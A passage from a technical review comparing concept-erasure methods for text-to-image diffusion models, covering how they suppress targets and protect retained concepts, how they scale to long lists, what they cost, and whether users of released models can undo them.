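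This is the same square-root growth as in weight edits, for a simple reason. A cross-attention projection W multiplies the edited embedding, and

W(c − (c·t)t) = (W − W t tᵀ)c.

The right-hand side is an ordinary weight edit. A projection that acts on every prompt is therefore equivalent to changing the weights, and any advantage has to come from acting on some prompts and not others. (SAFREE's failure in the test with 2,072 concepts was of the opposite kind, since it left nearly all the targets in place.)

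### A vocabulary in place of a word

Projecting away a single word's direction, or deleting the word, often fails to remove the concept because neighbouring words still carry traces of it, as with "puppy". *CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same for "naked". When a prompt contains that word, the vectors for "smile" and the end-of-prompt marker also change, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 can still draw sexual content from them after the vector for "naked" is removed. SEOT also suppresses the target in the end-of-prompt vectors, but someone has to specify the target word.

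CE-SDWV first has a language model list words related to the target concept, add synonyms and write sentences that use them. The text encoder processes these sentences, and the method collects the vectors of the related words and the end-of-prompt markers in one matrix. Each vector also contains information from the rest of its sentence. The method uses a singular value decomposition to separate the target from this other information, assuming that the few strongest directions in the matrix represent the target because all the sentences share it.

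For each token in a user's prompt, the method appends the token to the matrix, repeats the decomposition, sets the strongest components to zero and takes what remains of the token. Adding one vector hardly changes the matrix's main directions, so the result is close to projecting the token away from all of those directions at once.

The edited embeddings tend to produce images with poor detail, so CE-SDWV adjusts them further to bring the noise predictions closer to those for the original prompt. Those predictions also contain the target, so the method removes the part of each adjustment that lies along the target's directions before applying it.

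On the 4,703 risky prompts, a detector found 84 exposed body parts with CE-SDWV, compared with 743 for the unedited model, 111 for MACE and 316 for SEOT. CE-SDWV barely changed the scores for everyday pictures. Their FID went from 14.04 to 13.66, and their CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 30.80.

That result is for a single target. Removing targets this thoroughly would become a problem on a long list, because each one now takes up several directions instead of one. With ten directions per target, for example, 77 unrelated targets would be enough to fill all 768 dimensions. The method also processes every token of every prompt without first checking whether the target is there, so it would apply every removal on the list to ordinary prompts too.

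### Removing only what is specific to the target

Activation-level methods can apply the same projection deeper in the network. AdaVD, a 2025 method, works on the values v = W_V c that cross-attention computes from each token. It records the target's value t in advance, and during generation it replaces v with

v − δ (t·v)/(t·t) t.

The factor δ is a gate that rises smoothly from near zero as the angle between v and t shrinks.

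CARE, the method that *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* proposes, keeps this formula and the gate but chooses another direction to remove. The value for Snoopy includes features that all cartoon characters share, and removing those harms the others. CARE therefore records the values b₁ to b_M of a few retained concepts, called anchors (here they are concepts to protect, not replacements for the target), and computes

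d = Σ⁻¹t, where Σ = (1/M) Σₘ bₘbₘᵀ + γI.

The matrix Σ is large in directions that the anchors use heavily. Multiplying t by the inverse of Σ shrinks those parts of t and leaves the parts that distinguish the target from the anchors. CARE then subtracts the component of v along d instead of along t.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents what cartoon characters share and the second represents what is specific to Snoopy. Snoopy's value is (0.6, 0.8), and the only anchor is another character at (1, 0). With γ = 0.5, Σ has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal, so d = (0.6/1.5, 0.8/0.5) = (0.4, 1.6). The table compares three choices of direction, with the gate fully open.

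| Direction removed | How far the other character moves | Length left of Snoopy |
|---|---|---|
| Snoopy's full value, as in AdaVD | 0.60 | 0 |
| CARE with γ = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| CARE as γ approaches 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

With a large γ, the method reduces to AdaVD. A γ near zero gives a strict null-space rule, which leaves the anchors untouched but also leaves the generic part of Snoopy in place. Experiments show that whether that generic part still looks like Snoopy depends sharply on γ. When the target was Bruce Lee, the CLIP score fell from 30.77 in the unedited model to 17.19 with γ = 0.2, but only to 30.01 with γ = 0.1, so halving γ almost completely prevented the removal.

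CARE normally uses only six anchors, and two worked almost as well. A few anchors can represent features that hundreds of characters share, which gives CARE an advantage over SPEED, which has to list the retained concepts it protects. The choice of anchors matters more than their number. Removal of Bruce Lee was weaker (22.88 instead of 17.19) when the anchors were concepts close to him in the model, and pictures of Tom Cruise changed more (an FID of 9.98 instead of 6.53). The concepts closest to the target most need protection, but they contain much of what makes the target recognisable, so protecting them protects the target as well.

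To remove several targets, CARE computes a direction for each and subtracts the token's components along all of them. If the directions overlap, the shared part is subtracted more than once. For example, if two targets had the same direction and a token's component along it were 0.6, CARE would subtract 0.6 twice and leave −0.6. Making the directions perpendicular first prevents this. The next table shows the results for removing Snoopy, then Mickey Mouse as well, then SpongeBob too. FID is again measured against the original model's pictures, and Mickey Mouse's CLIP score was 26.57 before any edit.

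| Method | Pikachu FID, 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | Legislator FID, 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | Mickey Mouse CLIP score, 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 23.89 | 31.77 | 39.83 | 18.26 | 23.69 | 25.31 | 22.35 |
| AdaVD | 5.79 | 5.84 | 6.86 | 6.07 | 6.43 | 7.26 | 19.73 |
| CARE | 4.74 | 4.98 | 6.86 | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.55 | 22.56 |

Both activation-level methods, CARE and AdaVD, changed retained concepts far less than the gated adapter, SPM. The damage still grew with each added target, even though no weights changed. By the third target, CARE no longer preserved Pikachu better than AdaVD did, and it removed Mickey Mouse less thoroughly. The paper reports only speed for ten targets.

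Some of CARE's figures for SpongeBob are also inconsistent, and at least one of them is probably wrong. After the removal of Snoopy alone, SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, which would normally mean that SpongeBob had largely disappeared from the pictures. Yet the FID was only 7.42, which means that the pictures had hardly changed. When Mickey Mouse was removed too, the CLIP score was back at 27.24.

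### Replacing activations

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) overwrites activations instead of subtracting from them. It does this in the feed-forward layers, which process each position of the picture separately after attention has mixed in the text.

A language model first writes ten prompts that contain the target and a harmless version of each. For nudity, one prompt might describe a naked swimmer, and its counterpart a swimmer in some cheerful scene. The generator runs on both, and ActErase scores how important each activation is in the two runs. It marks the activations that matter more in the run with the target, subject to a threshold, and stores the marks as a mask M of ones and zeros. It also stores x_avg, the average activations from the harmless run. During generation, it replaces the activations x with

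M ⊙ x_avg + (1 − M) ⊙ x,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Marked activations take the harmless average, and the rest stay as they are.

This worked very well for nudity. The detector found 6 exposed body parts, compared with 665 for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the FID on everyday captions improved slightly, from 17.00 to 16.65. But the result depends on replacing few activations. A looser mask raised the FID to 36.73, a still looser one raised it to 55.09, and replacing all the activations raised it to 84.57.

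The mask applies whatever the prompt says. Overwriting an activation with a constant has much the same effect as disconnecting it and adding a constant to the layer's output, which a weight edit could also do. ActErase should therefore harm retained concepts as a weight edit would, and it does. Sun and colleagues removed ten kinds of object, one at a time, and measured how much of its accuracy a classifier kept on the other nine. It kept 70% on average, but only 38.53% after the removal of "cassette player". Their comparison with other methods covers four of the ten objects. Removing these four did the least damage, and their average is 82%.

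To remove several targets, ActErase takes the union of their individual masks and averages the replacement values where masks overlap. Sun and colleagues measured 30,000 everyday pictures after removing up to ten objects together.

| Measure | Unedited | 1 removed | 3 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.00 | 20.85 | 20.98 | 20.10 | 21.13 |
| CLIP score | 31.38 | 30.72 | 30.35 | 30.24 | 30.35 |

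They conclude that quality declines as the number of concepts rises because the method replaces more activations. The explanation is reasonable, but the table barely supports it. Nearly all of the loss came from removing the first object, and removing the next nine added 0.28 to the FID. The choice of first object matters much more, since removing only tench, a fish, gave an FID of 16.62 and removing only churches gave 24.83.

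Everyday captions may be the wrong place to look for side effects. When Sun and colleagues removed violence, self-harm, sexual content and shocking images together, the model "almost ceased generating human figures". Human figures weren't a target, but they were presumably affected because people appear in the example prompts for all four concepts. This also makes the removal figures look better than they are, since a picture without people can't show a naked person. The share of pictures flagged as sexual fell from 54.5% to 3.1%.

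The combined effect of the masks on a long list would depend on how much they overlap. If each mask covered a random 1% of the activations, ten would cover about 10%, a hundred would cover 63%, and two thousand would cover nearly all of them. The flat results up to ten objects suggest that the masks for objects either cover less than 1% each or are largely the same.

AdaVD performs very differently in these experiments than in the CARE paper. After using AdaVD to remove Picasso's style, Sun and colleagues measured an FID of 220.43 and a CLIP score of 14.90 on everyday captions, which indicates that image generation had collapsed. They suggest this happens because everyday captions contain many common concepts with some link to the target. But the same paper reports that AdaVD left 582 of the 665 exposed body parts in place, and that its images for the risky prompts matched their text about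 as well as those from other methods. A method that barely acts on nudity should not ruin everyday images, so a faulty setup seems more likely. The CARE paper reports no test on everyday captions that could settle the question.

### Applying only the targets that a prompt involves

In the three-coordinate example, Pikachu's vector shrank to a length of 0.64 because the projection removed both targets from every prompt. Suppose the system instead checks each prompt and removes only the targets it matches. A request for Pikachu on a skateboard matches neither target and goes through unchanged. A request for Snoopy with Pikachu matches one, so the projection removes Snoopy's direction from all the tokens, and Pikachu's vector shrinks to 0.8. Adding another thousand targets to the list changes neither result, as long as the check doesn't pick any of them by mistake. With this check, the damage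 depends on how many targets the prompt involves and on the check's errors, rather than on how many targets the provider has.

*GrOCE* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea. It treats the text encoder's vocabulary as a network, connecting two words if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.3. To remove "bear", it spreads a score from that word along the connections, so that words with many short routes to "bear" score highest. It keeps the eight highest-scoring words within two connections of "bear", which might include "grizzly" and "panda". It then subtracts the components along those eight words from each token of a prompt such as "Black bear plays on the beach", weighting each component by how close the token is to that word. It leaves prompts that don't contain the target unchanged.

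Han and colleagues report an FID of exactly 0 for every retained character and style, whether they removed one, two or three targets. These zeros follow from the design. The test prompts for Pikachu don't involve Snoopy, so the generator gets the original prompt and draws the original picture. The zeros show that the check didn't go off by mistake on these prompts, but they don't measure how well Pikachu would survive in a picture with Snoopy. The results for the targets fit this explanation too, since Snoopy's CLIP score was 16.92 regardless of how many other targets were on the list.

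Han and colleagues write that their method "scales perfectly" to several targets, because each addition only means more connections to cut. But they tested quality with at most three targets, and the hard part of a long list is telling similar names apart. A fixed quota of eight words suits "bear", which has plenty of true subtypes, better than a particular celebrity, who has hardly any. The celebrity's quota could fill up with other celebrities, whom the provider wants to keep. Han and colleagues found that accuracy dropped as they raised the quota.

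### Targets that the prompt never names

A user who asks for "a poodle running in the park" hasn't written "mammal", but the picture will contain one. Dai and colleagues built their method, HGSS, for such cases. It extends Semantic Surgery, which estimates from CLIP similarity whether a target is present in the prompt and then subtracts the target's direction. Similarity is a poor guide to "poodle" when the target is "mammal", so HGSS looks for other evidence first:

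1. It checks whether a phrase in the prompt matches the target's name, wholly or in part.
2. If not, it looks both up in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by category, and searches for a path between them. "Poodle" lies below "mammal", so HGSS selects it.
3. For names that WordNet lacks, such as those of styles and brands, it falls back on CLIP similarity.

HGSS has some rules to prevent false alarms. A bat is a mammal, but HGSS doesn't flag "baseball bat" because the whole phrase doesn't name a mammal. It also ignores very general categories like "object", which would make a car and an apple count as related.

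The edit itself is a subtraction,

c − α Σₖ ωₖ (E(tₖ) − E(∅)),

where E(tₖ) is the encoding of a selected phrase, E(∅) that of an empty prompt, and the weights ωₖ add up to one. For a fixed α, each phrase therefore gets a smaller share of the edit when a prompt involves several.

Subtraction can also detach adjectives from their nouns. Removing "car" from "a blue car next to a dog" may turn the dog blue. To counter this, HGSS adjusts the embeddings at three points early in generation so that each remaining adjective affects the same part of the picture as its noun.

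Dai and colleagues tested both parts on SEE, a benchmark of side effects with 5,056 variants of 79 objects. Evasion measures how much a target still appears through related words. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Version | Target still present | Evasion | Related concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Surgery | 25.30 | 29.54 | 31.22 |
| With the new detection | 9.88 | 12.19 | 21.39 |
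| With the adjustment for adjectives | 24.71 | 29.40 | 31.31 |
| Full HGSS | 8.08 | 10.02 | 30.04 |

Better detection removed far more of the targets. On its own it also lowered preservation by about ten points, but the adjustment recovered most of that loss. The preservation scores can be compared only within this table, because the weight edits were tested on a different set of retained concepts. The evasion scores can be compared with those for the weight edits, which did badly. MACE scored 81.34 and UCE 84.25, against 91.65 for the unedited model, so removing a category by its name left most of its members in place.

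On UnlearnCanvas, HGSS again removed more objects than Semantic Surgery (94.27% compared with 90.16%), but this time accuracy on the other objects fell from 98.27% to 94.63%. HGSS did best on animals, with an evasion score of 1.56, and worst on indoor objects, with 25.45. Many indoor objects have compound names, and the rule that spares baseball bats also spares some of these objects when they should be removed.

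A dictionary of categories suits targets like "mammal", but a provider's list would consist largely of celebrities, characters and artists. Categories help little there, because the category "actor" doesn't distinguish an actor who should be removed from one who should be kept. For such names, HGSS has to rely mostly on matching words and on CLIP similarity, much like SPM's gate, and the tests don't include a long list of such names.

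Other prompts evoke a target through the scene without naming it, as with the jockey at the racetrack. Dai and colleagues point to a harder case, where the target is "rose" and the prompt is "a flower". Whether a rose appears depends on the random noise from which generation starts, so no analysis of the prompt can predict it. Suppose a fifth of the pictures show roses. A system must either edit the prompt, which interferes with the four in five pictures that are harmless, or leave it alone and let every rose through. The same trade-off underlies the overlap theorem, and here it arises without any change to weights or activations.

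A check on the activations can avoid that choice if it runs after the picture has begun to take shape. GLoCE's gate uses regions of the picture, so it can respond to a rose that the prompt never mentioned. CARE is also an activation-level method, but its gate depends on values that come from the text alone, so it would miss that rose.

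## What do the alternatives cost, and who can switch them off?

A method that separates target concepts from retained ones well can still be too slow for a long list or too easy for a user to disable. The table compares the main families of methods on five practical points. Times are averages per concept on a single graphics processor.

| Method | Time per concept | Added size per concept | Extra time per picture | To withdraw a removal | If users have the weights |
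|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED (closed-form edit) | 0.05 s | None | None | Recalculate the edit without it | Removal is part of the weights |
| Concept Ablation (fine-tuning) | 90 s | None | None | Retrain from the original model | Removal is part of the weights |
| MACE (merged adapters) | 17 s or 140 s | None | None | Merge again without its adapter | Removal is part of the weights |
| SPM (gated adapters) | 1.2 h | 0.05% of the model | 0.15 s per adapter | Delete its adapter | Users can leave the adapters out |
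| CPE (gated modules) | 7 min | | 1.4 s with 2,072 concepts | Delete its module | Users can leave the modules out |
| MoEraser (shared module) | 14 s | 0.004% of the model | 0.6 s with 2,072 concepts | Retrain the module | Leaving it out spoils the pictures |
| SLD (change during generation) | None | | 0.3 s | Take it off the list | Users can leave it out |
| SAFREE (prompt-level) | | | | Take it off the list | Users can leave it out |

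The last two columns follow from how each method works. Only the entry for MoEraser in the final column rests on an experiment.

### Time to remove a concept

Closed-form edits are by far the fastest. Li and colleagues timed five methods on their celebrity lists, in seconds.

| Method | 10 removed | 50 removed | 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| SPEED | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
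| RECE | 2.5 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| MACE | 207 | 936 | 1,736 |
| Concept Ablation | 900 | 4,500 | 9,000 |

Concept Ablation takes the same training time for each concept, so removing ten times as many celebrities takes ten times as long. SPEED's running time hardly grows, probably because most of its computation is on matrices whose size doesn't depend on the number of concepts.

Times from different papers are hard to compare. Removing 50 celebrities with MACE took 936 seconds in this test but 1.95 hours when Seo and colleagues ran it, more than seven times as long. Preparing training data took about half of the longer time, but the remaining 0.93 hours is well over three times the 936 seconds measured here. The gap is larger for Concept Ablation, which took 90 seconds per concept in this test and 24 minutes according to Lyu and colleagues.

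Comparisons within one paper are safer. Seo and colleagues measured three methods on their short and long lists. Their own method, ETC, trains the MoEraser module.

| Method | Hours, 50 removed | Hours, 2,072 removed | Seconds per picture, 50 removed | Seconds per picture, 2,072 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 1.95 | 80.7 | 5.61 | 5.61 |
| CPE | 6.0 | 241.7 | 6.45 | 7.03 |
| ETC | 0.91 | 7.37 | 5.76 | 6.17 |

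The total time given for ETC on the long list is doubtful because it doesn't match the sum of the two stages, 5.58 hours of data preparation and 2.76 hours of training, which is 8.34 hours. ETC is about ten times as fast as MACE with either total.

ETC's average of 14 seconds per concept applies only when the provider removes the whole list at once. To add a concept later, the provider has to retrain the shared module, which took 2.76 hours for the full list. An SPM adapter takes 1.2 hours to train, regardless of how many others there are, and a provider can train many in parallel.

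Lyu and colleagues present SPM as faster than fine-tuning, but that depends on how many models the provider edits and how many pictures it generates. In their example, a provider removes 20 concepts from five related models and then runs 60 prompts on each. This takes 24.5 hours with SPM, 40.25 with Concept Ablation and 70.25 with ESD. SPM takes the least time because the provider trains the adapters once and reuses them on the other four models, whereas fine-tuning must be repeated for each model. With only one model, SPM would be the slowest of the three, at about 24 hours compared with 14 for ESD and 8 for Concept Ablation.

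The example also assumes very few pictures. Twenty adapters raise the time per picture from 3 to 6 seconds. After about 19,200 pictures, the extra time cancels out the 16 hours of training that SPM saves over Concept Ablation, and that is a small number of pictures for a commercial service.

Adapters also don't always transfer fully to related models. One that removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed on some prompts in models others derived from it, until Lyu and colleagues doubled its strength.

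### Storage and delay

One SPM adapter adds 0.05% to the model's size, so 2,000 of them take up as much space as the model itself. MoEraser uses about 75 million parameters for 2,072 concepts, or 7.6% of the model's size. Per concept, that is about a fourteenth of what SPM needs.

The delay per picture differs even more. According to Lyu and colleagues, generating a picture with c SPM adapters takes 3 + 0.15c seconds, or 18 seconds for 100 concepts and more than five minutes for 2,072. With CPE, going from 50 to 2,072 concepts adds 0.58 seconds. One likely reason is that SPM puts an adapter in every linear and convolution layer of the image network, while CPE corrects only the key and value projections.

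SPM's formula assumes that every adapter runs for every picture. Each adapter's gate depends only on the prompt, so a provider could calculate all the gate values first and run only the adapters whose gates are clearly open. The delay would then depend mostly on how many targets the prompt involves. But skipping the other adapters could allow some targets to appear in the picture.

Seo and colleagues found that generating pictures took 10% longer with MoEraser than with MACE when both had removed 2,072 concepts. MACE's merged weights add no delay. The researchers still describe MoEraser's added time as negligible, since it runs only once, at the first denoising step.

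### The bill for 10,000 concepts

The next table extrapolates the published figures to 10,000 concepts, assuming that these figures keep growing at the same rate and that the provider removes all the concepts in one operation on a single processor.

| Method | Preparation | Added size | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 2 minutes | None | Unchanged |
| MoEraser | 40 hours | 37% of the model | 8 seconds |
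| MACE | 2 or 16 days | None | Unchanged |
| Concept Ablation | 10 days | None | Unchanged |
| CPE | 49 days | | 9 seconds |
| SPM | 500 days | 5 times the model | 25 minutes |

None of the preparation times is prohibitive for a company with hundreds of processors. SPM's 500 days, for instance, become five days on 100 processors. The delay per picture is harder to accept because every user experiences it on every request. The estimates for MoEraser are the least certain, since its designers choose the module's size for each list.

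The differences grow if requests arrive one at a time and the provider repeats the joint removal after each. Over 10,000 requests, SPEED would need about eight days of computing in total, while Concept Ablation would need about 143 years, too long for a provider to start again with each request.

However, speed alone isn't enough reason to choose a method. SPEED could process 10,000 target concepts in minutes, but with 2,072 targets it was already suppressing the concepts it was meant to keep about as much as those it was meant to remove.

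### Taking a removal back

A provider may have to reverse a removal, for example because an artist has agreed to license a style or a court has rejected a claim. With SPM, the provider deletes one adapter and leaves the others alone. With a prompt-level method, the provider takes the concept off a list, which is just as simple.

Weight edits have no separate part to delete, so to restore a concept, the provider has to take a saved copy of the original weights and edit it again with the remaining concepts. For a closed-form edit this takes seconds. With UCE, the provider can also subtract the concept's terms from the two running sums and recalculate the edit from those. With MACE, the provider has to merge the adapters again without the one for that concept.

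Fine-tuning takes the most work to reverse. If the provider removed all the concepts jointly, it has to train again on the ones that should stay removed, which would take about two and a half hours with Concept Ablation for 99 celebrities. If it removed them sequentially, it has to return to the version from before the removal it wants to undo and repeat every later removal.

MoEraser is closer to fine-tuning here than to SPM, because the provider has to train the shared module again.

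### Hosted and released models

On a hosted service, users send a prompt and receive a picture, while the text encoder, the image network and any adapters run on the provider's computers. Users can try to word a prompt so that a gate stays closed, but they can't remove the gate. The provider can also add other protections, and Lyu and colleagues suggest combining their adapters with safeguards such as prompt filters and checks on finished pictures.

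Someone who runs a released model on their own computer can leave out any separate component, so they can undo an SPM removal as easily as the provider can. Li and colleagues call external modules and changes made during generation "fragile in open-source settings", and give this as a reason to edit the weights.

A provider could try to get both advantages by merging the adapters into the weights before release. But a merged adapter is a fixed matrix, so SPM would lose its gate. Li and colleagues measured the resulting damage by removing Snoopy, then also Mickey Mouse, then also SpongeBob. Each time, they computed the FID for pictures of Pikachu, which should not change.

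| Method | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM with its gate | 19.82 | 27.13 | 37.51 |
| SPM without its gate | 25.95 | 42.63 | 66.15 |
| SPEED | 16.81 | 22.51 | 21.40 |

Without the gate, the damage is greater from the start and grows faster. By the third removal, it is three times the damage from SPEED, which was designed as a fixed edit. So for a model that users will run themselves, a good weight edit is a better choice than merged SPM adapters, at least for short lists of concepts.

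### A module that the model cannot do without

Seo and colleagues try to keep the advantages of a separate module, MoEraser, without letting users discard it. They deliberately damage the model by adding noise to the layer that passes the text embeddings to the image generator, concentrating it in the directions that the targets' embeddings use. They then train MoEraser further to adjust the embeddings so that the damaged layer gives the same output as before. A user who deletes the module is left with the damaged model.

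To test this, they removed 50 celebrities and generated pictures with and without the module. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of pictures in which a face detector recognised the celebrity, and the last shows the CLIP score on 1,000 everyday captions.

| Version | Targets | Retained celebrities | Everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.35 | 90.86 | 31.01 |
| Damaged model with MoEraser | 0.24 | 89.37 | 30.87 |
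| Damaged model without MoEraser | 0.08 | 7.16 | 23.36 |

Deleting the MoEraser module didn't bring the targets back, and it also ruined images of most of the retained celebrities. Seo and colleagues call the resulting model unusable. That is a little too strong for everyday pictures, where the model scored 23.36, higher than the 20.13 they measured for UCE after it had removed 50 celebrities.

Both the kind and the amount of noise matter. When noise of the same overall strength was spread over all directions, the module could repair less of the damage, and retained accuracy reached only 79.28%. With very little noise, the pictures barely changed, so a user would have had no reason to keep the module. Ten times the chosen amount lowered retained accuracy to 85.21% even with the module in place, and a hundred times lowered it to 0.04%.

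These results apply to a user who deletes the module and runs what is left. They don't measure how well the model would resist attempts to repair it. Editing the weights doesn't guarantee deletion either, because researchers, including Seo and colleagues, have recovered removed concepts from edited models.

A determined user can get around any safeguard of this kind on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model in most of these experiments, because the original weights are already public. Weight edits and modules like MoEraser can make a difference only if the provider has never released the unedited model. Even then, they cover only the concepts on the list at release. A provider can apply later removal requests to a hosted model for all users at once, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded.
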